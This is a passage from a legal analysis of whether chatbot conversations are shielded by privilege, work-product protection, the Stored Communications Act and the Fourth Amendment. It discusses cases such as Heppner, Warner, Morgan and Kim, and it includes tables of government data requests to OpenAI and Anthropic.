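On attorney-client privilege, Roth and Wexler think Rakoff should have applied the necessity test from *Kovel*, which in their reading covers helpers the client chooses. A client could try to show, for example, that he needed a chatbot to organize his information before a meeting, or to put a vague idea into words a lawyer would understand. The lawyer could support him with an affidavit. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) raises the case of a defendant who uses an AI translator, which is very close to the interpreter in Friendly's opinion.

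Roth and Wexler would go further and apply *Kovel* when a lawyer lacks time. They describe public defenders in San Francisco who were so overworked that they risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases. Their clients might reasonably believe that the lawyers can't do enough research alone. One objection is that courts have mostly applied *Kovel* where the lawyer lacked a skill, such as accounting or a foreign language. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting too, so lacking a skill is not really distinct from lacking time.

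This argument is clever, but it may extend privilege too far. Almost any useful help saves a lawyer time, and the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Ackert* (1999), which Roth and Wexler cite, that a conversation isn't privileged merely because it "significantly assisted" the lawyer. If a lawyer's lack of time is enough to make help "necessary", it's not clear what help the word excludes. A court could limit the argument by asking for evidence of the particular lawyer's workload, although few public defenders will want to swear that they could not prepare a case properly.

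Heppner would probably have lost under the necessity test as well. He had a team from Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm, and nobody suggested that it lacked the time or skill to plan a defence to fraud charges. His reports were an unrequested first attempt at the lawyers' own job, rather than a translation of something they couldn't follow. His strongest point is that the documents affected the defence strategy, but this shows only that they were useful. Roth and Wexler concede in a footnote that the test might not have changed the result, but add that the record would have been fuller if the parties had argued the case on that basis.

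Heppner was at least in a better position than someone who asks a chatbot first and hires a lawyer later, since *Kovel* generally doesn't protect conversations that happen in that order. A defendant with poor English and an overloaded public defender would have a much stronger case if they had used a chatbot to write out a timeline of events the night before their only meeting with the lawyer.

### Notepad or consultant

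In a March 2026 essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog, Elizabeth Guo argues against the necessity test. As Roth and Wexler summarise the argument, a chatbot is a tool, so using one in confidence to prepare to talk to a lawyer is like writing on a notepad. Guo cites cases in which courts protected notes that clients had made in Google Docs and Google Slides before speaking to their lawyers, without asking whether the clients had needed Google's software.

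Roth and Wexler object that, unlike a notepad, a chatbot answers questions, and people use it to acquire expertise they don't have, which makes it more like a consultant. To claim privilege for a conversation with a human accountant, a client has to show that it was necessary for the legal advice, and it would be odd if a client who asked Claude the same questions didn't have to. Dropping the requirement for chatbots would also protect prompts that contributed nothing to the advice. But Roth and Wexler acknowledge that chatbots may fall between Google Docs and a human expert, in which case courts might accept a weaker showing than necessity.

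Both sides have a point, because a chat contains two kinds of material. The messages Heppner typed for his lawyers look a lot like notes, while Claude's replies look more like a consultant's report. But courts would struggle to protect one without the other, since a reply usually reveals what was asked.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that builds AI for courts, concentrate on waiver. In a Wall Street Journal column, excerpted in beSpacific's *A Judge Mistakes the Claude Chatbot for a Person*, they argue that telling a secret to an outsider matters because a person might repeat it, while software can't testify or call the police. They also think Rakoff missed the point about word processors, which is that writing a confidential memo in Google Docs doesn't destroy a privilege, though no one says Google Docs creates one.

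McCormack and Klapper set out a fuller test in a Sedona Conference Journal article, which Langan and colleagues summarise. A court would first ask whether the information was privileged, then whether the technology had exposed it to one of three risks: testimony, compelled production, or voluntary disclosure by a recipient with independent legal standing.

They are right about Google Docs, and their argument seriously challenges Rakoff's footnote on waiver, because the advice Heppner received from his lawyers was probably privileged before he typed it in. The argument gives much less support to a claim of privilege for the strategy reports themselves. A client can't waive a privilege that never existed, and as Roth and Wexler point out, Rakoff's main ruling was that the chats were unprivileged from the start. McCormack and Klapper would still need something like Guo's argument or the necessity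 test to show that the chats were privileged.

The outsider in this case is Anthropic as well as Claude, which is also a problem for the claim that software can't call the police. A court can order a company to produce its records, and a company can decide to report a user. Chats with Claude therefore appear to carry two of the three risks in McCormack and Klapper's test. Their best reply is that the same is true of files held by Google and Microsoft.

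### Does monitoring destroy confidentiality?

That reply is hard to answer, because if a provider's right to read and disclose what users write is enough to defeat confidentiality, email and cloud documents should fail for the same reason. Langan and colleagues mostly defend Rakoff, but they accept that traditional cloud providers have similar terms and that those terms have not destroyed confidentiality. In a 2017 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association allowed lawyers to use cloud services if they take reasonable security precautions. The opinion concerns the lawyer's duty of confidentiality and doesn't bind a judge on privilege, but it is decent evidence of what clients can reasonably expect.

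An email provider carries a client's message to a lawyer, whereas a chatbot's provider runs the system that receives the message. This difference only repeats the point made under the first element, that no lawyer took part in the conversation. It doesn't show that the conversation was less confidential.

Training is a better candidate. Langan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers made language models reproduce parts of their training data. In 2021 one team extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in January 2026 another reported extracting large portions of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three rival models. A distinctive sentence from one user's chat could in theory appear in an answer to someone else. Roth and Wexler think incriminating details tied to a named client are unlikely to get out this way. They are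 probably right, because a well-known book may appear in training data many times, while Heppner's reports would probably have appeared once, if at all. Langan and colleagues say only that the risk is hard to put at zero.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic trained on Heppner's chats. In December 2024 the company said that it did not train on customers' data by default, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024). An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed training on conversations only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or if the company had flagged the conversation for a safety review. By January 2026, according to Langan and colleagues, the policy allowed training unless users opted out. Rakoff's opinion dates the chats only to 2025 and doesn't mention Heppner's settings. In *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result*,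 Kemp agrees that Heppner should have lost on other grounds, but says the judge treated the broadest rights Anthropic had reserved as decisive without checking which product and training preferences applied.

The remaining difference is misuse monitoring. A provider that scans every conversation and has staff read the suspicious ones looks more like the jail in *Mejia* than a storage company that could open a file but rarely does. Scanning alone can't be decisive, because email providers also scan messages for spam and malware. Having staff read conversations and pass some of them to the police is a stronger argument against privilege. Rakoff relied on the provider's data collection, training and right to disclose, and did not discuss scanning for misuse, so *Heppner* doesn't establish that safety monitoring by itself defeats privilege.

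A right to disclose also cannot be enough by itself to defeat the privilege, because lawyers have one too. Purcell's client did not lose the privilege merely because Purcell reported the arson threat to the police. Anthropic's policy differs in its breadth. The legal profession's rules give lawyers narrow exceptions that are fixed in advance, whereas Anthropic wrote its own exceptions, which covered disputes and litigation in general.

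A provider's promise to disclose conversations only to prevent serious violence or under a court order would therefore support a much better argument than Heppner had. That argument might still fail if a court followed *Auster* rather than *Chase* and treated the published policy as a warning that ended confidentiality. Even if it succeeded, it would satisfy only the second element, and a lawyer would still need to be involved in some way.

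Another drawback of basing the decision on terms of service is that companies draft them broadly to protect themselves and can rewrite them when they like. If confidentiality depends on the wording, a company can remove its users' protection by editing a page that few of them have read. Roth and Wexler would instead ask whether the client took reasonable steps to keep the conversation secret, and they don't think this requires studying the terms.

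### The appeal and tools for businesses

A jury convicted Heppner of fraud in May 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office didn't mention the Claude documents when it announced the verdict, so it's hard to tell whether they affected the verdict. *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in October Heppner replaced his lawyers, the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and he was reportedly planning an appeal.

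Defendants in federal court normally can't appeal until they are sentenced, so the Second Circuit may not rule on the chats for a long time. It might also avoid the question, for example by finding that the documents did not affect the verdict. Until it decides the question, other judges are free to disagree with Rakoff, as he did with *Shih*.

Rakoff's opinion concerned a "publicly available" chatbot. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public tools and providers with different privacy policies among the questions he left open, but Bloomberg Government says his reasoning extends to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Whether privilege covers these tools probably depends on which element is in dispute. A contract that bans training and tightly limits disclosure would address most of Rakoff's points about confidentiality, but it would not make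 the chatbot a lawyer. An employee who asks it a legal question on her own initiative has much the same problem as Heppner. If the company's lawyers had told her to use it to gather facts for them, she could at least rely on Rakoff's remark about direction by counsel.

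## Litigants without lawyers and the work-product rule

Rakoff's remark about direction by counsel doesn't help people who have no lawyer. They can't claim attorney-client privilege either. A woman suing Delta Air Lines without a lawyer kept ChatGPT open during her deposition (questioning under oath before trial) and refused to say whether she was entering the questions into it, citing the privilege. According to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, the court barred this use of ChatGPT and told her that the privilege requires an attorney.

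Litigants like her have done much better with work-product protection, the weaker rule for material prepared for a lawsuit. In the first half of 2026, several trial judges relied on it to keep AI conversations from the other side, and some explicitly declined to follow *Heppner*.

### Warner and Morgan

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff ruled against Heppner from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment dispute with Gilbarco after her lawyers withdrew. The company demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti denied the request, first because Gilbarco had filed it more than two weeks after the deadline.

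Patti also gave reasons that would have defeated Gilbarco's request even if it had been on time. The federal civil rule on work product covers documents that a party prepares for litigation, so Warner could rely on it without a lawyer. Patti thought the information was barely relevant, if at all, and told the company that its "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate". He also refused Warner's request for Gilbarco's internal investigation reports, because both privilege and work-product protection covered them. He wrote that each side was trying to get at the other's thought processes.

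Other judges have relied heavily on *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, although the employer in that case never asked to see any chats. Archie Morgan, a Black manager, alleged that V2X fired him because of his race and in retaliation for protected complaints. V2X said it dismissed him after a complaint and a thorough investigation. A protective order, which limits what litigants may do with each other's confidential material, covered some of the documents. V2X wanted to add new terms on AI to the order and to learn the name of Morgan's AI tool so that it could check the tool's safeguards. Morgan, who had no lawyer, replied that his choice of tool was itself work product.

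Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell first decided, at some length, that the work-product rule can protect a self-represented litigant's use of AI. She then ordered Morgan to name any AI platform he had used for V2X's confidential documents, because he hadn't explained how the name would reveal his strategy. Roth and Wexler point out that the work-product ruling was arguably dictum, meaning that the decision did not depend on it. They seem to be right, because she could have assumed that the rule applied and still made Morgan name the tool. Either way, a magistrate judge's order doesn't bind other courts, so its influence depends on how good its reasoning is.

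### The subpoena for Recchio's ChatGPT account

Whereas Gilbarco and V2X made their requests to the litigants themselves, Alpha Tech Lending and its co-plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI. They accuse John Recchio, Alpha Tech's former president, of breach of contract and unfair competition, which he denies. The subpoena sought the prompts, uploads and outputs he had used to write court filings and messages in the case, along with any others in his account that specifically mentioned Alpha Tech, two of the plaintiffs or the claims. The plaintiffs wanted to examine the "basis, accuracy and authenticity" of his claims and defences, according to the Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Recchio, who was representing himself, asked the court to quash (cancel) the subpoena.

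Justice Rhonda Fischer did so in June 2026 in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a case in the Nassau County Supreme Court, which is a trial court. New York law protects material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation", unless the other side shows substantial need and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Fischer set out these tests but did not apply them to the separate parts of the subpoena. She quoted *Morgan*, called its reasoning persuasive and quashed the whole subpoena.

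This makes sense for the prompts Recchio used to draft court papers. It's less convincing when applied to every chat that mentioned a company he used to run, since some of those could have been ordinary business questions. The plaintiffs said they would appeal, and Fischer's order doesn't rule out a court later requiring OpenAI to produce records. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's rules on AI use.

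### Why telling a chatbot isn't telling the opponent

Sharing a privileged conversation with an outsider usually waives attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection is harder to lose. Litigants waive it only by showing the material to an opponent or disclosing it in a way that makes an opponent substantially more likely to get it. The work-product rule exists to stop each side from taking the other's preparation, and showing a draft to a friend doesn't normally help the opponent.

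Patti relied on this test and added that chatbots are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. The second point has the same problem as McCormack and Klapper's argument about *Heppner*: a company runs the tool and can read the conversations. But Patti didn't really need that point, because under the work-product test it's enough that OpenAI was not Warner's opponent and had no obvious reason to pass her chats to Gilbarco.

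Dominguez Braswell accepted that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' data for training and other purposes, but thought people could still reasonably expect some privacy, as Gmail users do. She also argued that chatbots deserve more privacy than email in some respects because companies design them to invite personal disclosures. That argument is weaker, because inviting disclosures doesn't keep them private, and the research she cited found that users often don't appreciate what happens to what they share. Her better point was that an opponent is very unlikely to see the chats unless a court orders their disclosure.

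None of these three judges discussed misuse monitoring, but their test suggests that monitoring weakens work-product protection much less than it weakens attorney-client privilege. A safety reviewer at OpenAI who read Warner's drafts would be an outsider, but not her opponent. Criminal cases are harder because the opponent is the government. If a provider reports users to the police, a prosecutor could argue that typing a defence strategy into its chatbot makes disclosure to the opponent substantially more likely. The defendant could reply that providers look for signs of danger, and that a request for help with cross-examination is unlikely to trigger a report.

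Protective orders use a stricter standard. Under Dominguez Braswell's new terms, neither side may put the other's confidential documents into an AI tool unless the provider's contract bars it from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model, bars it from disclosing them to outsiders except when essential to delivering the service, and requires it to delete them on request. She expected this to rule out most free or cheap AI tools, and conceded that it would disadvantage people without lawyers.

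ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) explains why chatbots can be private enough for Morgan's strategy but not for V2X's documents. Waiver of work product depends on whether an opponent is likely to see the material, whereas a protective order typically forbids disclosure to anyone outside a fixed list.

The order's terms also bear on safety monitoring, though nothing in the order suggests that the judge had it in mind. Morgan had proposed banning any service that allows its staff to review uploaded data. The judge didn't adopt his wording, and her terms don't ban internal review. But read literally, they exclude a provider that reserves the right to report users to the police, because such reports aren't essential to delivering the service.

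### Whose preparation does the rule protect?

Rakoff had held that work-product protection exists to protect lawyers' thinking and doesn't cover what a client prepares without a lawyer's direction. Dominguez Braswell gave two reasons for not following him. First, *Heppner* was a criminal case, while the federal civil rule expressly covers material prepared "by or for another party or its representative". Second, Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate, so the two can't act separately.

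The first reason is strong. As she explained, some courts before 1970 had protected only lawyers' work, and the drafters amended the rule that year to include material prepared by or for a party. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's rejection of the work-product claim surprising. The second reason covers fewer people than the rule's text does. If the rule covers what "a party" prepares, it should also cover what a party with a lawyer prepares alone.

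Texas judge Grant Dorfman protected chats of that kind in June 2026. Kris Tate, an executive in a lawsuit over a car dealership buyout, had lawyers but consulted ChatGPT about the case without their direction. Dorfman read the chats privately, then protected most of them. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he agreed with *Warner* and *Morgan* and expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*. He ordered Tate's side to hand over some pages that weren't work product and to identify the discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT. He had not yet decided whether sharing them violated the protective order.

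Dorfman's ruling will carry less weight than a full opinion because it was a minute entry, a brief note in the court's record. ACEDS also argues that the result depends on Texas's work-product rule, which covers material prepared "by or for a party", and that Tate would probably have lost in federal court. The federal civil rule uses almost the same phrase, so the wording can't fully explain the difference. But ACEDS is probably right about federal courts in Texas, for a different reason.

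Those courts must follow the Fifth Circuit, which held in *United States v. Davis* (1981) that materials a client prepares never qualify as work product. The Eleventh Circuit, which split from the Fifth later that year, inherited the precedent. Roth and Wexler cite a 2017 case in which a federal judge in Alabama applied it and denied protection to notes that a defendant named Jimenez had emailed himself about what he wanted to discuss with his lawyers. If those notes don't qualify as work product, a chatbot conversation is unlikely to qualify either.

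Roth and Wexler point out that *Davis* is very hard to reconcile with the text of the civil rule. Trial judges can't overrule an appeals court, but not all of them apply *Davis* strictly. Dominguez Braswell cited two decisions from Georgia, which is also in the Eleventh Circuit. One protected a plaintiff's diary, and the other found persuasive support for letting self-represented plaintiffs claim the protection.

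Baker Donelson counted at least eight opinions on AI chats and discovery in roughly four months, none from an appeals court. In one, *Tym v. Cerno*, the judge adopted *Morgan*'s reasoning for a self-represented plaintiff but limited the ruling to "this case only". So a litigant's protection still depends heavily on which court hears the case.

### People who have to be their own lawyers

Roth and Wexler's argument that the federal rules protect what litigants prepare themselves also applies to criminal cases. The criminal rule that Rakoff thought irrelevant to seized documents is in one way more protective than the civil rule, because it has no exception for substantial need. It doesn't govern warrants or grand jury subpoenas, which prosecutors usually use to get a defendant's documents. But Roth and Wexler point out that courts have required a showing of substantial need for grand jury subpoenas,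 so work-product protection can still apply outside discovery.

Roth and Wexler are also concerned about people who can't get a lawyer. Americans have no general constitutional right to a free lawyer in civil cases, even if they could go to jail, and a criminal defendant has one only if the court actually imposes a jail sentence. Roth and Wexler imagine a poor defendant who has to assess a plea offer, pick a jury and prepare cross-examinations alone. If he plans all this with a chatbot and prosecutors can read the conversations before trial, they learn his whole strategy. Prosecutors couldn't have obtained the same prompts if a lawyer had typed them.

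Dominguez Braswell similarly argued that courts hold self-represented litigants to the same standards as everyone else and should therefore give them the same protections. This argument strongly supports *Warner* and *Morgan*, but it supports Heppner's claim much less because a large law firm represented him.

Even these rulings don't treat litigants with and without lawyers equally. Dominguez Braswell read the civil rule's extra protection for lawyers' opinions and theories as not covering a party's own. Roth and Wexler note that some courts have extended this protection to people without lawyers, while others have not. Under the fairness argument, these litigants should have it, because their own theories are their side's only legal strategy.

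### Where the protection stops

Without that extra protection, an opponent can obtain a litigant's chats by showing a substantial need for them and the lack of a reasonable substitute. Opponents will probably rarely be able to show this in civil cases, because they can question the litigant under oath and demand the underlying documents. It's easier to imagine them succeeding when a chat contains the only detailed account of an event that the litigant no longer remembers.

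Roth and Wexler accept that the doctrine also excludes material made for ordinary business purposes or when a lawsuit or prosecution is only a speculative possibility. If an employee asks a chatbot whether her manager can cut her hours, a year before she considers suing, that chat would probably not be protected. Her later request for help drafting the complaint probably would be. The earlier chat may be more damaging, because she wrote it without thinking that anyone else would read it.

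Medical and personal conversations generally fall outside the work-product rule, even if they later become important in a lawsuit. Patti's order protecting Warner's use of AI also required her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. If she had described her distress to ChatGPT for comfort and not to prepare her case, work-product protection would not have covered the conversation. The psychotherapist privilege from *Jaffee* would not have applied either, because it covers conversations with licensed professionals.

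## United States v. Kim: warrants for chat records held by the provider

Heppner's chats came from a search of his home. In *United States v. Kim*, federal prosecutors in Manhattan instead served OpenAI with a warrant for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT prompts. His lawyers asked the court to quash the warrant, arguing that it would expose privileged material. In June 2026 Judge Lorna Schofield refused, without deciding whether the prompts were privileged. Her ruling fits a general rule that privilege doesn't stop the authorities from carrying out a valid warrant, though it can limit what investigators may read afterwards.

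### The motion to quash

In August 2025, prosecutors charged Richard Kim with securities and wire fraud over Zero Edge, a start-up he founded to build an online casino app. According to *Tech Company CEO Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he raised about $4.3 million from investors, moved about $3.8 million of it into a personal cryptocurrency account, and used investors' money for speculative trades and online gambling.

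By May 2026, ahead of the trial, prosecutors had suggested that the defence was surprising them with a claim of gambling disorder. Kim's public defender denied surprising them, according to *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026). A record of what Kim had asked ChatGPT about his case could have shown prosecutors what defence he was planning.

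The defence filed its motion on 15 June, arguing that the warrant was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal both work product and the substance of Kim's conversations with his lawyers. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) report in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that Kim described his use of AI tools as "case-related research". The government replied with much the same arguments that had worked against Heppner.

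Schofield told OpenAI the same day not to respond to the warrant until she had ruled. A week later she denied the motion but still allowed Kim to claim privilege over specific items.

Other courts have reached the same result. Roth and Wexler cite a 2025 decision involving Google, which found that courts had "uniformly rejected" customers' attempts to use privilege to block a warrant for stored communications before it was carried out. Courts have a practical reason to reject these attempts, since a judge can't easily rule on privilege for thousands of unsorted messages, and a suspect who could demand a hearing first would have time to destroy evidence.

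The worry about evidence being destroyed is much weaker when a company holds the records. OpenAI could preserve Kim's prompts while a judge considered them, as it presumably did during the week Schofield's interim order was in force. So a court could let the defence identify privileged chats before prosecutors received anything, with little risk to the evidence, although the usual practice is to sort the material after the government has it.

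### Filter teams and special masters

The government usually gives seized material to a filter team of prosecutors and agents who aren't working on the case. The team looks for privileged items, often by searching for lawyers' names and email addresses, holds those back, and gives the rest to the investigators. If the two sides disagree about an item, a judge decides.

A court can instead appoint a special master, typically an experienced outside lawyer or a retired judge, to do the sorting. Roth and Wexler cite a 2018 Arizona case in which the court did so. They also cite a 2021 Eleventh Circuit decision that approved a filter team under a stricter procedure. The people claiming privilege reviewed the documents first, and the team could pass disputed items to investigators only if those people agreed or a court ordered it.

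The obvious weakness of an ordinary filter team is that it works for the government. In 2006 the Sixth Circuit compared the arrangement to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse, and cited an earlier case in which a filter team had let privileged material through. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit objected that judges should decide what is privileged. A special master avoids much of this problem but costs money and takes time, which matters to a defendant in jail awaiting trial.

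Chatbot records are especially hard to filter. An email to a lawyer shows the lawyer's address, but a client preparing for a meeting with a lawyer might type "help me explain why I moved the money" without mentioning the lawyer. The legal standard is also in dispute. Prosecutors in *Kim* argued that exchanges with a chatbot are not privileged, and a filter team that accepted this argument would have no reason to withhold any of them. Schofield's offer to hear claims about specific items is therefore much more useful if the defence sees the records before the investigators do.

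### How to get records from a provider

A warrant is one of several ways to obtain a provider's records. For email and similar services, the rules come mainly from the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 statute that distinguishes the content of communications from other account information, such as the user's name, payment details and login times. If the SCA covers chatbots, prompts and answers are content. The table lists the main ways to obtain records, assuming the SCA applies.

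| Route | What it can obtain | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil subpoena from a party to a lawsuit | Account information, but not content | Relevance to the lawsuit; a lawyer can usually issue it without asking a judge |
| Government subpoena | Basic account information, such as name, payment details and login times | Relevance to an investigation; no prior approval from a judge |
| Court order under the SCA | Other account records, but in practice not content | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
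| Search warrant | Content and everything else | Probable cause, and a description of what the government may take |
| Emergency request | Content and everything else, if the provider agrees | The provider's good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury |

The text of the SCA is less protective than the table suggests, because it lets the government obtain some stored content with only a subpoena or court order. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held this part of the statute unconstitutional, and prosecutors now normally get a warrant for content.

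The SCA has no exception that lets a covered provider hand over content in response to a civil subpoena, so litigants normally have to ask the user for it. A New York judge quashed the subpoena for Recchio's ChatGPT account on work-product grounds, but the SCA would have been another objection. OpenAI (2026) tells civil litigants that it produces only what the law permits and notifies users first where it can. The SCA doesn't stop a court from ordering users to produce their own chats, however, as a court in Texas did with some of Tate's.

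Users may not hear about a government demand in time to object. The SCA allows a court to forbid the provider from telling them, for example when telling them might lead someone to destroy evidence. Kim was unusually well placed to challenge his warrant because he already had a lawyer and a pending case.

### When a provider may disclose voluntarily

The SCA generally forbids covered providers to disclose content, but Cheon and colleagues list several relevant exceptions. A provider may disclose content with consent or to protect its own rights or property, and may disclose it to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. It may also give the police inadvertently obtained content that appears to concern a crime. A separate law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they discover.

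The emergency exception permits but does not require a provider to disclose, and it depends on what the provider believes in good faith. OpenAI's policy for government requests (2026) uses almost the same wording. The exception also applies without a request, so it is the most natural legal basis for proactively reporting a planned attack.

The exception for inadvertently obtained content fits misuse monitoring poorly. A technician who comes across a confession while repairing a server has found it inadvertently. It's hard to say the same of a company that scans every conversation for signs of violence and sends the suspicious ones to staff. If a court agreed that such monitoring isn't inadvertent, a provider could still report an imminent shooting as an emergency but would need another exception to report an old burglary. That would be a sensible distinction, close to the one the therapy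 cases draw between preventing harm and proving guilt.

Consent could undo this protection, though. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, arguing that the user had agreed to terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If agreeing to terms like these counts as consent under the SCA, a provider can write its own exception. Courts should be reluctant to accept that, because Congress would have had little reason to define an emergency if terms of service could replace that definition.

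### Does a 1986 law cover talking to a machine?

All of this assumes that the SCA applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it for early email and for businesses that sent data to outside computers for storage or processing. The Act covers an "electronic communication service", which lets users send or receive electronic communications, and a "remote computing service", which offers the public computer storage or processing.

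Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that panellists at a 2026 privacy conference thought many chatbots probably fit both definitions. Neither definition mentions a human recipient. A chatbot takes in a user's text, processes it on a distant computer and stores the result, which closely resembles remote computing. The panellists also thought that prompts could count as content, because the SCA defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. They accepted that a court might disagree because the statute's definitions are outdated.

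There are good textual arguments on the other side. The ban on disclosing content held by an electronic communication service covers only content in "electronic storage", which the law defines as temporary storage during transmission or storage for backup. A chat history that the user opens every day is arguably neither. For remote computing services, the ban doesn't apply if the provider is authorised to access the content for purposes other than providing storage or processing, so it may not cover a company that reserves the right to train on conversations. Misuse monitoring might also count as another purpose, although a provider could reply that safety checks are part of running the service.

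The SCA also lets a recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. An email provider carries messages between other people, but when someone writes to ChatGPT, the only recipient is a system that OpenAI runs. If OpenAI counts as the recipient, it could consent to its own disclosures, and the statute would restrict it very little. A court could avoid this by treating the chatbot as a computer that the user operates, as McCormack and Klapper do in the privilege debate.

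Cheon and colleagues leave the question open and use the SCA only as a benchmark. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, reports that OpenAI cited the SCA when it asked a court to seal the chats of the person behind the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and that a federal judge refused the request in December 2026.

### The third-party doctrine and Carpenter

If the Stored Communications Act doesn't apply, users must rely on the Fourth Amendment to keep the government from obtaining their chats without a warrant. The main obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed it in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers.

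In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to phone location records. The government had obtained a robbery suspect's records with court orders under the Stored Communications Act, which require less than probable cause. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search and generally needs a warrant. It reasoned that location records reveal far more about a person's life than bank statements do, and that people don't really share them voluntarily, because phones produce them automatically and modern life is hard without a phone.

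According to Perkins Coie, panellists argued that both reasons apply to chatbots. Chats can directly reveal a person's medical worries, beliefs and relationships, which investigators have to infer from location records. Chat histories also let the police look back in time cheaply. The claim that chatbots are becoming as indispensable as phones is weaker, because a phone transmits its location without its owner doing anything, while people choose what to type into a chatbot.

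The Supreme Court weakened this objection in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a "geofence" warrant, a warrant for data on every device near a place at a given time. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining the suspect's location data from Google was a search, and sent the case back for a decision on whether the warrant was reasonable. As Suarez and Mieczkowski explain, the Court rejected the argument that users give up their privacy by letting Google collect the data. It compared a location history to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers.

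*Chatrie* concerns location data and doesn't mention AI, so Suarez and Mieczkowski rely mainly on *Warshak*. In that case, the government had obtained thousands of a businessman's emails without a warrant, and the Sixth Circuit held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider. Emails are the better comparison because people write them deliberately, as they do chats.

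Opponents of a warrant requirement can respond that an email provider carries messages to someone else, while a chatbot's provider receives them itself. The Constitution does not protect a secret told to a friend who repeats it to the police. A lawyer quoted by Winston & Strawn expects the government to argue that users have no privacy interest in chats that companies use for training. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones the government taps, because the users had "voluntarily submitted" their communications (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

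In *Warshak*, the court also said that a provider's mere ability to read email doesn't defeat the user's privacy, but that a stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" messages might. A provider that announces that it scans conversations for misuse comes close to that description. Users have a decent counterargument in *Chatrie*, where the court refused to treat ordinary use of a service as giving up privacy from the government. On balance, the case for requiring a warrant looks stronger, but no Supreme Court decision settles the question for chats.

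The difference matters in court because judges often exclude evidence obtained in violation of the Fourth Amendment, but the SCA doesn't require them to exclude evidence obtained in violation of the statute. A warrant requirement wouldn't have helped Kim, though, because prosecutors already had a warrant. It also gives privileged chats no more protection than any other chats.

A warrant requirement might protect users more from "reverse" demands, in which the police start with a prompt and ask the provider who typed it. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI, unsealed in Maine in 2025, concerned one user in a dark-web investigation. Stanford CIS (2025) asked how OpenAI would handle a demand covering many users, since its policy required requests to identify the accounts "unambiguously". Misuse monitoring makes this question more pressing, because a company that can search all its conversations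 for bomb-making questions may struggle to argue that it can't run a similar search for the police. The Fifth Circuit has already rejected geofence warrants as unconstitutional general warrants, and the same objection would apply to a search of everyone's chats.

### How often chats reach the authorities

Government demands are still few but rising quickly. The table combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for late 2024 and late 2025. For early 2026, it uses only the figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. As of July 2026, the latest government-request report Anthropic listed covered late 2025.

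| Government requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| OpenAI: non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| OpenAI: emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Anthropic: content | 0 | 2 | – |
| Anthropic: non-content | 1 | 20 | – |
| Anthropic: emergency | 0 | 0 | – |

Requests to OpenAI for content thus rose about elevenfold in 18 months. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The report doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may often doubt an officer's claim of an emergency, or some requests may have been incomplete.

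These reports count requests from governments, so they leave out civil subpoenas and cases in which a company contacts the police on its own. They also give little indication of how often chats become evidence. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Washington Post review of public records and local news that found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is probably much higher, because police and litigants don't present everything they collect.

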